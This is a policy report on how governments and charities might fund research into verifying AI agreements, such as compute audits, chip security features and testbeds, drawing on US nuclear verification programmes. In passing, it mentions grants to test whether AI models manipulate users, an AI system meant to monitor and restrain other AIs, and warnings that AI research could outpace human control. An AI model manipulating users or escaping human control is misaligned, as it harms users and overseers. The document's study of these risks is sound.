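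Both kinds receive money from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research. Its Scaling Trust programme aims to let AI agents negotiate and check one another securely. A method that lets an agent prove a claim without revealing private data might also help an inspector. The *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026) invites teams to build open-source tools or develop the theory behind them. *ARIA*, a funding notice from Innovate UK Business Connect, gives the programme's total budget. ARIA's other programme, Safeguarded AI, is further from arms control. It uses formal verification to make critical computer systems safer, according to a second notice from Innovate UK Business Connect.

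The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models and supports outside research. It runs the Alignment Project, which pays for work on making AI systems follow human intentions. The project's money comes from a coalition that includes foreign institutes, charities and companies such as Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. AISI itself will receive another 120 million, according to *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026). The article gives this sum in euros, but its dollar conversions match pounds.

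Among charities, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has an open call for AI governance work that is highly relevant to global catastrophic risks. Verification could well qualify, though the call also covers much other work, including training programmes. The Foresight Institute's *Coordination and accountability* call lists "agent monitoring, and verification projects" among its examples for systems of many AI agents.

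One small proposal does address AI agreements directly. On Manifund, a website where donors can support individual projects, a postdoctoral researcher has applied for money to develop zero-knowledge proofs of how much computing a company used to train a model. According to the Manifund page, *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols*, the applicant already had about $60,000 from Coefficient Giving for career development, but not for this project. The idea resembles the zero-knowledge warhead inspections described earlier. A company would prove that it had stayed below an agreed limit without showing anyone the model. According to an AI-written appraisal on the page, the main doubt is whether such proofs could ever be cheap enough for the largest training runs.

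The table compares funding for this related work with spending by US agencies. "Announced" means that a funder has publicly promised the money, though the recipient may not have spent it.

| Funder | Amount | Term | Recipient | Purpose | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA, Scaling Trust | Nearly £50 million | 3–18 months per project | Teams, £100,000 to £3 million each | Secure dealings between AI agents | Applications accepted in batches |
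| ARIA, Safeguarded AI | £59 million | – | Research teams | Proving that critical systems work as specified | Partly awarded |
| AISI and partners | £27 million | From July 2025 | 60 grant holders so far | AI alignment | First grants announced |
| British government | £120 million | – | AISI | Additional funding | Announced in October |
| Canada and Germany | C$300 million | – | LawZero, a non-profit | Building safer AI systems | Announced |
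| Nvidia | $250 million in computing | Five years | British researchers | Safety of AI agents | Announced in October |
| Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and ARIA | Up to $10 million | – | Researchers, up to $1 million each | Risks from many interacting AI agents | Awards due in autumn |
| Founders Pledge | $700,000 | Six months for one of two grants | FAR.AI and Apart Research | Testing whether AI models manipulate users | Announced |
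| US Commerce Department | $15 million | Each year | Its AI testing centre | Testing AI models | Annual budget |
| NNSA | Part of $200.1 million | Fiscal 2027 | National laboratories | Testing AI models' nuclear knowledge | Requested |
| NNSA | Part of $49.2 million | Fiscal 2027 | National laboratories | Export controls, including chips | Requested |
| Energy Department | $159 million | – | 12 projects | Using AI for science | Announced in October |

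None of these twelve entries is specifically for checking an agreement between states. The two grants from Founders Pledge, an organisation that directs donations, come closest to funding compliance checks. They pay non-profit groups to develop or run manipulation tests that could help the EU's AI Office enforce the bloc's AI law. Founders Pledge says the office lacks the capacity to enforce it alone. But the EU can compel a company to cooperate, while an inspector from a rival country can go only where an agreement allows.

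The biggest sums are for general AI safety. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* describes a plan for an AI system that would monitor and restrain other AI systems. Nvidia's gift is computing resources worth $50 million a year, according to ANI's *NVIDIA to invest USD 250 million in UK AI safety research*. These would be much more useful to someone who needs to run large experiments than to a team designing a tamper-proof case. The fund described in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* supports research on accidents and conflicts among large numbers of AI agents.

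The table leaves out some possible funders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy also support AI safety work. The Pentagon's research agency DARPA, the National Science Foundation and the EU's research programmes fund computer science that verification might draw on. Their absence from the table doesn't show that they spend nothing on AI verification. Baker and colleagues suggest DARPA, philanthropists and AI safety institutes as funders for the research they recommend.

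### How US agencies spend their AI money

The Commerce Department's AI centre, known as CAISSI, is the main federal body for testing AI models. Lee and Hedlin report that it receives $15 million a year, compared with nearly $90 million for Britain's AISI. They also cite Stanford University figures showing that American developers released 59 notable AI models last year and British developers released one. CAISSI therefore has far more models to examine, with about a sixth of AISI's budget. Its budget is less than 2% of DNN R&D's.

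CAISI already works with AI models and the companies that build them, so it might be a suitable place for AI verification research. But Lee and Hedlin doubt that any government body will have enough computing power to run its own tests. If CAISI struggles to test models in the United States, it would need much more money to develop ways of checking them in China.

The U.S. government spends much more on using AI than on checking it. In July it pledged $5 billion to bring AI into federal science (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). In October eleven technology companies added $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing to the same effort, the Genesis Mission (MeriTalk, *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission*). OpenAI pledged $200 million, and Anthropic and Google pledged $150 million each. The Energy Department's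 own $159 million averages about $13 million for each of its twelve projects, nearly as much as CAISSI receives in a year.

These pledges show that AI companies will contribute to public research when they see a benefit. Scientists who learn to use a company's tools may become customers. The benefit of helping to build verification equipment is less clear, because the equipment would help outsiders inspect the company's own data centres.

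### What NNSA already does on AI

NNSA has two lines of AI work beyond the nuclear detection models that DNN R&D trains. In the first, it studies whether AI could help someone build a nuclear weapon. This work is part of Nuclear Threat Science, a programme that studies terrorist devices and stolen weapons. The Department of Energy wants to raise the programme's budget from $148.0 million in 2026 to $200.1 million in 2027, but gives no separate figure for AI. The budget also pays for experiments on explosives and nuclear materials and for classified studies of reactors, so the 35% increase does not measure growth in AI spending.

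Nuclear weapons specialists will evaluate what information leading AI models can provide about nuclear and radiological weapons. They can do this work at classified levels, and judging whether a model's answer is dangerously correct may require classified knowledge. NNSA also plans to study whether AI tools, combined with publicly available computer codes, could strengthen an adversary's nuclear capabilities. It is developing a standard framework for these assessments as the models improve.

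This work could contribute to an AI agreement that required developers to test models for dangerous knowledge. NNSA's specialists would be well qualified to write the nuclear part of the test. But a rival government would also need proof that the developer had tested the same model it later released and was not hiding another one. Evaluating a model that a company hands over voluntarily doesn't prove either of these things.

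The second line of work concerns export controls. NPAC has requested $49.2 million for securing industrial supply chains. Part of this would strengthen the laboratories' expertise in semiconductors and other sensitive technologies, so they can help write and apply export rules. The nonproliferation programmes expect to provide about 10,000 technical reviews of export licence applications in 2027, for many kinds of goods. NPAC also analyses trade data to help enforcement agencies find goods that reach a forbidden buyer through a third country.

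Tracing chip shipments could help answer the question about hidden data centres, because inspectors would know roughly how many chips to look for. But export controls are meant to deny technology to rivals. NNSA does this without their consent and has no reason to share its methods with them. Counting chips under an agreement would require data that both sides accept, including data on chips that China makes for itself.

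### Who asked for verification tools in 2026

The most prominent request came from 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, the signatories warned that automated AI research could accelerate progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They said the world lacks the tools to deliberately slow development across the industry, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They did not call for an immediate slowdown, and they named no sum of money or agency.

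Some people who doubt that slowing AI is wise still want verification research. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are not certain that slowing AI would do more good than harm, but they chose verification as one of seven areas for government action. They were looking for policies that would cost little or bring clear benefits even if the feared acceleration never came. Their reasoning is close to the argument for standing funding.

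*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests starting with domestic rules and extending them abroad later. That would change the research priorities, because American auditors could rely on court orders and company records more than inspectors in a rival country could, so they might not need the most secure hardware.

In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He and OpenAI's Sam Altman have both supported placing outside auditors inside their companies to help verify safety claims, according to the Business Times article *Pacing AI development is possible. How can Singapore contribute to this?*. The article welcomes the idea but argues that companies cannot police themselves and that a global slowdown would require verification methods all sides trust. It proposes Singapore as a place to bring the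 parties together and test the methods.

By November, proposals had become more specific. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) calls for AI companies to report regularly how they use their computing power and let independent auditors check the reports, ideally with government support. He argues that nearly every serious limit on AI research depends on such reports, because a company could otherwise do forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

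Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example in which a company spends 64% of its computing power on making AI more capable and 19% on serving customers. A rule would require the company to move computing power from the first activity to the second. An auditor would have to tell the two apart, since a company could disguise an experiment as ordinary customer use. Larsen and Dean's rough estimate is that capping capability research at 15% of computing power from January 2027 would delay the most rapid phase of AI progress by about a year. That starting date leaves no time for the research that Baker and colleagues describe, so the first audits would have to rely mostly on company records, staff and existing equipment.

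The US and Chinese governments have moved more slowly towards anything that needs verification. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that the two sides would meet for the new dialogue by November. ("Superintelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said the dialogue aimed to exchange methods for testing models before release, keep AI under human control and ensure that each side warns the other of serious incidents, according to UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*. Each side could do these things without inspecting the other, although sharing test methods might help them agree later on what inspectors should measure.

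Trump and Xi went slightly further at a summit in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said they agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this. The promise would be hard to verify because the methods that Baker and colleagues studied are meant to detect thousands of chips working for months, while a military system might run on a few chips at a secret site.

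Neither the July statement nor the dialogue, as Bessent described it, includes a budget for verification research. The American government is also unlikely to pay for tools that slow AI down, since Trump has said he opposes "anything to control or stifle" the technology.

### What public announcements leave out

Intelligence agencies may already spend money on monitoring foreign data centres, and their budgets would not show it. Such spending could matter a great deal, because national intelligence is one of the six layers and the hardest for outsiders to assess. Baker and colleagues left this layer and the two that rely on staff out of their summary list of research problems, partly because their own work was unclassified.

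Companies' internal spending is just as hard to see. Chip makers already build in some of the security features that verification would need, because customers want protection from hackers. They probably record that work as product development. The work may be the largest existing investment in verification technology, but a chip that protects a customer's data from hackers does not necessarily produce evidence that a foreign inspector would accept.

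Researchers also work on verification within broader grants and jobs, which the table does not capture. For example, it does not include the paid time of Baker and colleagues, who came from RAND, the University of Bristol and an AI evaluation institute. China's spending is even harder to trace from English-language sources. Lee and Hedlin note that several ministries and agencies divide responsibility for AI there, with no specialised safety centre whose budget an outsider could look up.

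Funding announcements can also overstate the resources available to researchers. Donated computing time is usually worth less to them than the same amount in cash, and a large multi-year total may include money that no one has yet awarded. GAO could identify NPAC's verification spending because NNSA gave the auditors access to its project records. A comparable figure for AI would require the same access to the records of many governments, charities and companies.

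## Whether the nuclear funding model would suit AI verification

NNSA's laboratories have the warheads, plutonium and weapons data that their research needs. In AI, private companies own the leading models and most of the advanced chips. Both change so fast that a five-year research award would span several generations. Early public funding could still be worthwhile, but a government that adapted the nuclear programme for AI would have to change where researchers work and how long their projects last.

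### Baker's case for preparing early

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) looks for lessons in three groups of agreements: those against the spread of nuclear weapons, those limiting American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and the test bans. Mauricio Baker, who later led the RAND paper on six layers of verification, wrote the study mainly as a contractor for OpenAI. He found that in each group the strongest verification system in wide use has had no known major failure, although weaker predecessors missed serious violations. The record is good but limited, because there were few known attempts to cheat and undetected cheating would not appear in it.

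Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying limits on large AI training runs would be no worse than problems governments have already managed. For example, Washington and Moscow told each other where their missile bases were, so asking states to disclose their data centres would have a precedent. His rough calculations suggest that inspecting data centres would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards, or less.

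He recommends two kinds of preparation:

- developing ways to check chips that protect secrets, resist tampering and don't cost too much;
- setting up a first, incomplete verification system that governments can strengthen quickly when politics allow.

Research money can produce methods for checking chips, but it can't create the first verification system, which needs legal powers and willing participants. The IAEA's safeguards first covered research reactors, then all declared facilities, and then secret ones after the discovery of Iraq's weapons programme. Baker found that changes the agency could adopt by majority vote, such as new inspection technology, spread faster than changes that each country had to ratify. Even a perfect copy of NNSA's research programme would therefore carry out only half of Baker's advice, because it wouldn't create that first system.

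The general case for early public funding rests on five claims:

1. The research takes longer than a negotiation.
2. Companies and charities will not sustain it.
3. A public body can get access to what researchers must test.
4. Officials can write useful requirements without a treaty text.
5. The results will still work when negotiators need them.

### Research time and negotiating time

Research on checking plutonium continued after the Trilateral Initiative talks ended, and American and Russian laboratories took seven more years to demonstrate the initiative's prototype. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) predicts that AI verification methods will also need substantial time. It recommends starting early, especially on work that needs "serial time", meaning steps that must be done one after another.

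Suppose a chipmaker needs two years to add a security feature that inspectors can rely on, and data centres then replace a quarter of their chips each year. Four years after the work begins, half the chips in use will still lack the feature. A bigger research budget might shorten the design stage, but it would not make data centres replace their chips sooner.

A crisis could shorten the political timetable and leave too little time for verification research that starts only when negotiations do. Baker and colleagues cite the responses to the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of September 2001 as evidence that severe threats can bring about deep and fairly quick cooperation, even between rivals. Governments that reached an AI agreement in such a hurry would have to use whatever methods already existed, as governments did with the 1963 test ban. Researchers would have more time if a binding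 agreement between the United States and China took years, as a sceptic might expect, and AI tools may also speed up their work.

Shared testing may also help bring about an agreement. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, cites the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that negotiators later built into the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. He adds that AI researchers cannot work that slowly.

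The claim about time is therefore convincing for hardware but weaker for staff interviews and whistleblower programmes.

### Whether anyone else would pay

Warhead inspection has never had a commercial market. Private foundations helped pay for several university experiments, but they could not have supplied highly enriched uranium or a secure site.

AI verification has better commercial prospects. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) describes two firms building verification tools. Lucid Computing, which has about 50 staff, is writing software that runs in a protected part of an AI chip and reports whether the chip is running a particular model or training one. Amodo Design re-runs parts of a job and compares the results with the original. OpenAI's support for Baker's study shows that an AI company will sometimes pay for early research.

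But a tool can sell well without being good enough for a treaty. According to Free Times, both firms' methods depend on the goodwill of the company under inspection and cannot find hidden data centres. A business customer may accept those limits, but a treaty inspector has to assume that a state is trying hard to cheat. The article also reports that Chinese distrust of Western verification technology grew after American lawmakers suggested tracking AI chips and disabling them remotely.

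Public money might not last either. The Atlantic Council's *AI innovation* reports that federal funding for AI research levelled off at about $3.3 billion a year over four years. Congress has also given the Energy Department, the National Science Foundation and the government's standards institute, NIST, much less than a 2022 law authorised.

The claim about private money is therefore only partly true. Companies may well develop tools for customers who want to prove what their chips are doing. A public funder would add more by paying for work with few buyers, such as searching for hidden data centres, trying to break existing tools and building equipment that both sides of an agreement could trust.

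### Who has access to the chips and models

MIT researchers took their warhead verification method to a national laboratory to test it on highly enriched uranium. In AI, by contrast, researchers in government would often have to ask a company for access. How much this matters depends on what they want to test.

| Research task | What it needs | Who could provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Trying out power meters and network taps | A working cluster that researchers can open and alter | Anyone who can buy the hardware |
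| Re-running parts of a declared training job | A modest model with complete training records | Universities, laboratories or companies |
| Showing that a method works at full scale | Thousands of chips running for months | Large AI companies, perhaps government computing centres |
| Checking security features built into chips | Confidential designs and samples | Chip manufacturers |
| Testing a leading model for dangerous knowledge | The model itself | Its developer |

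The first years of research would mostly involve tasks near the top of the table, which do not require a company's best model. Researchers could train a smaller model and falsify its records to see whether inspectors notice. Chip features are harder to study because a manufacturer may refuse to reveal its designs, which is a reason to start with devices that attach to existing chips.

#### What a testbed would need

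A testbed would need chips from several manufacturers and generations, including Chinese ones if the methods are to work in both the United States and China. It would also need a separate guarded cluster for re-running jobs, and a team rewarded for cheating successfully. Rented computers would not be enough, because a cloud provider is unlikely to let researchers open its servers and attach experimental equipment.

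If each chip cost $50,000, including its share of servers and networking, 1,000 chips would cost $50 million, or about 6% of DNN R&D's budget for 2026. This rough estimate uses an assumed price per chip and leaves out staff and electricity. A cluster of this size would be large enough to expose many design faults, but some problems might appear only in a data centre with a hundred times as many chips. To find those, researchers would need a pilot project at a company.

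The Energy Department's laboratories could host the testbed. They have secure buildings and decades of experience with information barriers. Several AI companies have also pledged computing power to the department's science programme. But a nuclear weapons laboratory is a poor place to host Chinese engineers. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, knows the companies better but is short of money and computing power. A company's own data centre would be the most realistic setting, as long as the company did not decide what the testers could see.

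No single site would do everything well. A secure American site could look for weaknesses too sensitive to publish, and a second site in a country such as Singapore could test equipment with foreign researchers.

#### Two proposals for public programmes

Congress could also compel companies to cooperate. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a Senate bill from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme for AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. They could not release a system without taking part, and would face fines of at least $1 million a day for breaking the rules.

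The programme would mainly test for dangers such as loss of human control or use by a foreign adversary. One provision closer to verification would require the department to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days of the bill's passage. The plan would have to include proposals for continuous monitoring of AI hardware.

The powers would solve much of the access problem for models that American companies develop. They would not cover companies that only make chips, or data centres in China. The bill also provides no money, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) describes the bill as a sign of continued interest from both parties, but notes White House warnings that regulation could hamper innovation and competition with China. The bill seems to have stalled, since LegisLetter's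 *S. 2938* lists the referral to a committee in September 2025 as the latest action.

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, suggests a new laboratory instead. Its paper *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes that the Commerce Department pay an outside organisation to run it, as the government does for most of the nuclear laboratories. This would help with recruitment. According to the federation, new PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for most federal employees, and senior researchers earn at least five times the cap.

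A small version would employ dozens of people and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For the full version, the federation points to the Software Engineering Institute, a defence research centre with about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. Recent centres of this kind took about 18 months to set up. The federation acknowledges past complaints about the model, including that the Energy Department micromanages and that laboratories take on work outside their original mission.

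The laboratory would test AI models and develop standards, and its methods could be useful to inspectors. But its proposed duties do not include verifying international agreements, and Chinese researchers would have good reason to be wary of it because it would also promote American AI exports and support export controls.

### Writing requirements without a treaty

DNN R&D writes its requirements without waiting for a treaty, which works best where an instrument already has regular users.

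Baker and colleagues argue that before inspectors could run the tests most AI rules would require, they would have to establish which models, data and code a developer had used. Researchers can work on that problem now.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026), which two PNNL staff members wrote in a personal capacity, describes a more basic difficulty. Nuclear inspectors take physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, but nobody has a comparable way to show in advance that an AI system won't behave dangerously. Experts also have not agreed on which abilities to prohibit.

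That is a strong objection to promising a test for "safe AI". It applies less to research on how developers use their computers, which inspectors can measure. Fujimoto and Benz themselves suggest monitoring the computing used to develop military AI. They suspect that computing power is a better indicator of danger in military AI than in AI generally, but present this as a hypothesis for others to test.

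Daley offers a clearer starting point: a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set size and let monitors follow it. A funder could turn this into requirements by deciding the smallest hidden run inspectors must be able to find, how reliably they must find it, and how soon.

Suppose inspectors check once a week, and each check has an independent 20% chance of exposing a secret training run. If the run lasts twelve weeks, they have about a 93% chance of finding it before it ends. If better chips shorten the run to four weeks, the chance falls to 59%. Finding it afterwards may be too late, because the developer could already have copied the model.

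The requirements would also have to limit what inspectors learn. Even a simple record of when chips were busy could reveal how often a company runs experiments or how reliable its equipment is. Daley warns that better analysis can make this worse, since software that finds cheating can also extract secrets from the same data. The inspected side may then share less, leaving more doubt about its compliance, so the other side may demand more access.

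Daley therefore wants equipment that separates evidence of compliance from everything else and lets the inspected side check what information left the building. The nuclear laboratories pursued a similar aim with information barriers. He considers it unproven that anyone could do this for large AI clusters against a hostile state.

Officials still cannot know which agreement they will get. They could write requirements for two or three hypothetical agreements, for example on declaring training runs, compulsory testing before release and a temporary pause. They could then give priority to methods that would help with all of them. Governments would still have to decide how much certainty is enough, as with the test ban.

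### How quickly the results would go out of date

The Michigan consortium, CVT, waited ten months between the call for proposals and the award, then ran for five years. If the length of task that AI can do doubles about every four months, it would grow nearly sixfold during the wait and then double fifteen times during the award. At that rate, if AI could do a one-hour task when the award began, it could do a task of about 33,000 hours by the end, or about sixteen years of full-time human work.

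That figure is too sensitive to the doubling time to plan around. Fist and colleagues give doubling times of five months for cybersecurity and seven months for software development. At five months, the one-hour task would grow to about two years of work, and at seven months, to between nine and ten weeks. Even at the slowest rate, what AI can do would change a great deal within one award.

Some verification methods, such as metering electricity, still work as AI models become more capable. But inspectors have to convert the meter reading into an amount of computing, and the conversion changes with each generation of chips. If new chips do twice as much work for the same electricity, inspectors using the old conversion would miss half the computing. The enrichment monitor used in Iran did not have this problem, because uranium-235 emits the same gamma rays today as it did when Los Alamos designed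 a forerunner in 1983.

Legal limits can also become outdated. If developers halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, a system that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 3 × 10²⁴ in five years, far below the threshold in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only after Congress passed a resolution and that resolution became law. Daley adds that some models now gain new abilities by computing for longer when they answer a question, without a new training run.

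The IAEA's early safeguards show the danger of building a system on assumptions that may not last. According to Baker, experts think the negotiators paid little attention to secret plants partly because they expected intelligence agencies to find and report them, and partly because they thought most countries could not master the whole process of making nuclear fuel.

The table gives a rough judgement of how well different kinds of AI verification research would last.

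| Research | What would make it outdated | How well it would last |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous abilities | More capable models | Months |
| Models of a chip's power use | New chips and training methods | One or two chip generations |
| Network taps | New connections between chips | One or two chip generations |
| Tamper-proof cases | Better tools for breaking in | Several years, with repeated attacks to test them |
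| Cryptographic proofs | A flaw in the assumptions or the software | Potentially decades, though the software needs updating |
| Inspection and interview procedures | New laws or ways of organising AI work | Many years |
| Trained people | Retirement or better-paid jobs | Whole careers, if they stay |

The distinction between short-lived and long-lived research matters more than the number of doublings. A funder could give long awards for cryptography and training, and fund projects tied to particular chips for about a year at a time. The testbed would check older methods whenever new hardware arrived. But because of the pay gap that the Federation of American Scientists describes, trained people, one of the longest-lasting results of the funding, could also be the easiest to lose.

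AI could also speed up this research. A capable system might find a flaw in a monitoring device before inspectors rely on the device, or it might help a cheating company find the flaw first. Which side would gain more is unclear, and repeated testing is the only way to find out.

### Critics of AI arms control

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) think the whole effort is misguided. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, they call it a "category error" to treat AI as a weapon that governments can count and cap. The same model can write a legal document and then a fraudulent email, with no change that an inspector could see. They argue that inspections can't control computing time, model weights or engineering talent, and that China would cheat while American courts would hold American companies to the rules. They want the United States to move as fast as possible and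 deny its rivals the chips, tools and expertise they need.

(They disclose that Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the section containing the "category error" argument, developing ideas from a conversation with one of them. This has no bearing on whether the argument is right.)

The example of the fraudulent email is persuasive against an agreement that tried to regulate every use of AI. It is much less persuasive against rules on the largest training runs, which need large data centres. The paper's own policy also depends on monitoring. The paper calls for export controls to cover cloud computing and chips already abroad, and describes an alleged scheme to mislead suppliers about where servers were going. Enforcing such controls would require better ways to tell where chips are and who is using them. Some verification research would therefore be useful even without an agreement, although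 export-control officers don't need a method that China would accept.

Martin and Kelly (2026) take the opposite view in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, arguing that governments can constrain the development of advanced AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. The disagreement is partly about facts that nobody has yet established. If independent teams repeatedly defeated the best available equipment, the critics would have a much stronger case. Finding out whether they can is a reason to pay for tests, but not to keep paying regardless of the results.

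Biological weapons are a more worrying precedent than nuclear ones. The convention banning them dates from 1972 and still has no formal verification system. Fujimoto and Benz blame three things, all of which are also true of AI: the number of governments and companies involved, the spread of research skills around the world, and the fact that most of the technology also has peaceful uses.

A large computing cluster is easier to spot from outside than a fermenter, which gives AI verification one advantage over biology. Daley explains that a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and looks much the same in each case. But a single cluster may also serve customers, scientists and the military. Verification therefore looks more promising for large training runs than for military AI in general, and a funder should be willing to leave some problems unfunded.

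### Five ways to organise the money

The table compares possible funding designs. The ratings are judgements, since nobody has yet tried most of these designs on AI verification at any scale.

| Design | Access | Speed | Independence | Foreign partners | Surviving political change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory programme | Good for secure sites, limited for company models | Slow to moderate | Free of AI companies but tied to US policy | Difficult | Good |
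| University consortium | Weak without outside help | Slow to start | Good | Easiest | Fair, but the subject may change |
| DARPA-style project | Moderate, through contracts | Fast | Tied to the military | Difficult | Poor once the project ends |
| Prize | None unless the organiser provides it | Fast once the task is clear | Good with outside judges | Good | Poor after the award |
| Philanthropic fund | Depends on companies' consent | Potentially fastest | Free of government but dependent on donors | Good, within the law | Good through elections, poor if donors lose interest |

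A laboratory programme's main advantage is that it lasts. DNN R&D has kept its funding under presidents of both parties. But its annual competition and three-year projects would be slow for work on current chips.

University consortia are better suited to cryptography, procedures and training, if someone lends them equipment. They can also find foreign partners most easily. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) notes that American and Chinese researchers already work together more than researchers from any other two countries.

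Bucknall and colleagues consider verification one of the safer AI subjects for rivals to study together, because proving a claim about a system seldom makes the system more powerful. The risks are that one side could hide a flaw in the equipment and use it later to fake compliance, or learn too much about the other's hardware. They suggest developing the technology in the open and paying people who find flaws. Working together might also make each side more willing to trust the result, which was difficult to achieve with the nuclear information barriers.

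DARPA, then called ARPA, funded Project Vela, which started about six months after a White House panel proposed the research. That was a faster start than CVT's, but the agency later cut its seismic budget sharply. A similar project could develop a network tap quickly, but another agency would need to agree in advance to maintain it.

Prizes suit problems with a clear test of success. A funder could offer $1 million to anyone who hides a training run from a particular monitoring system on the testbed. Baker and colleagues suggest a contest run by NIST as one way to test proposed methods by attacking them. Prizes work less well for open-ended research, because teams pay their own costs and most will lose.

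Charities can move quickly and pay for meetings or experiments that a government would find awkward. Their grants could cover early ideas and joint work with Chinese researchers, but a charity is unlikely to run a secure testbed for twenty years.

A permanent testbed supplemented by shorter awards would probably work best. If the testbed replaced its $50 million of hardware every three years and employed 60 people at $400,000 each, including overheads, it would cost about $41 million a year. That is about 5% of DNN R&D's budget and similar to the cost of the smaller laboratory that the Federation of American Scientists proposes.

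The hardest part would be keeping political support for the testbed while the president opposes anything that might "stifle" AI. The testbed would be safer with a user who needs it every year, as the Air Force has needed explosion monitoring. Export-control officials and companies that want more secure chips are the obvious candidates. But regular users influence what researchers study. DNN R&D now emphasises monitoring that needs no foreign consent, and an AI programme that depended on export-control officials could easily do the same. To prevent this, Congress could reserve part of the budget for equipment that a foreign inspector may examine freely.
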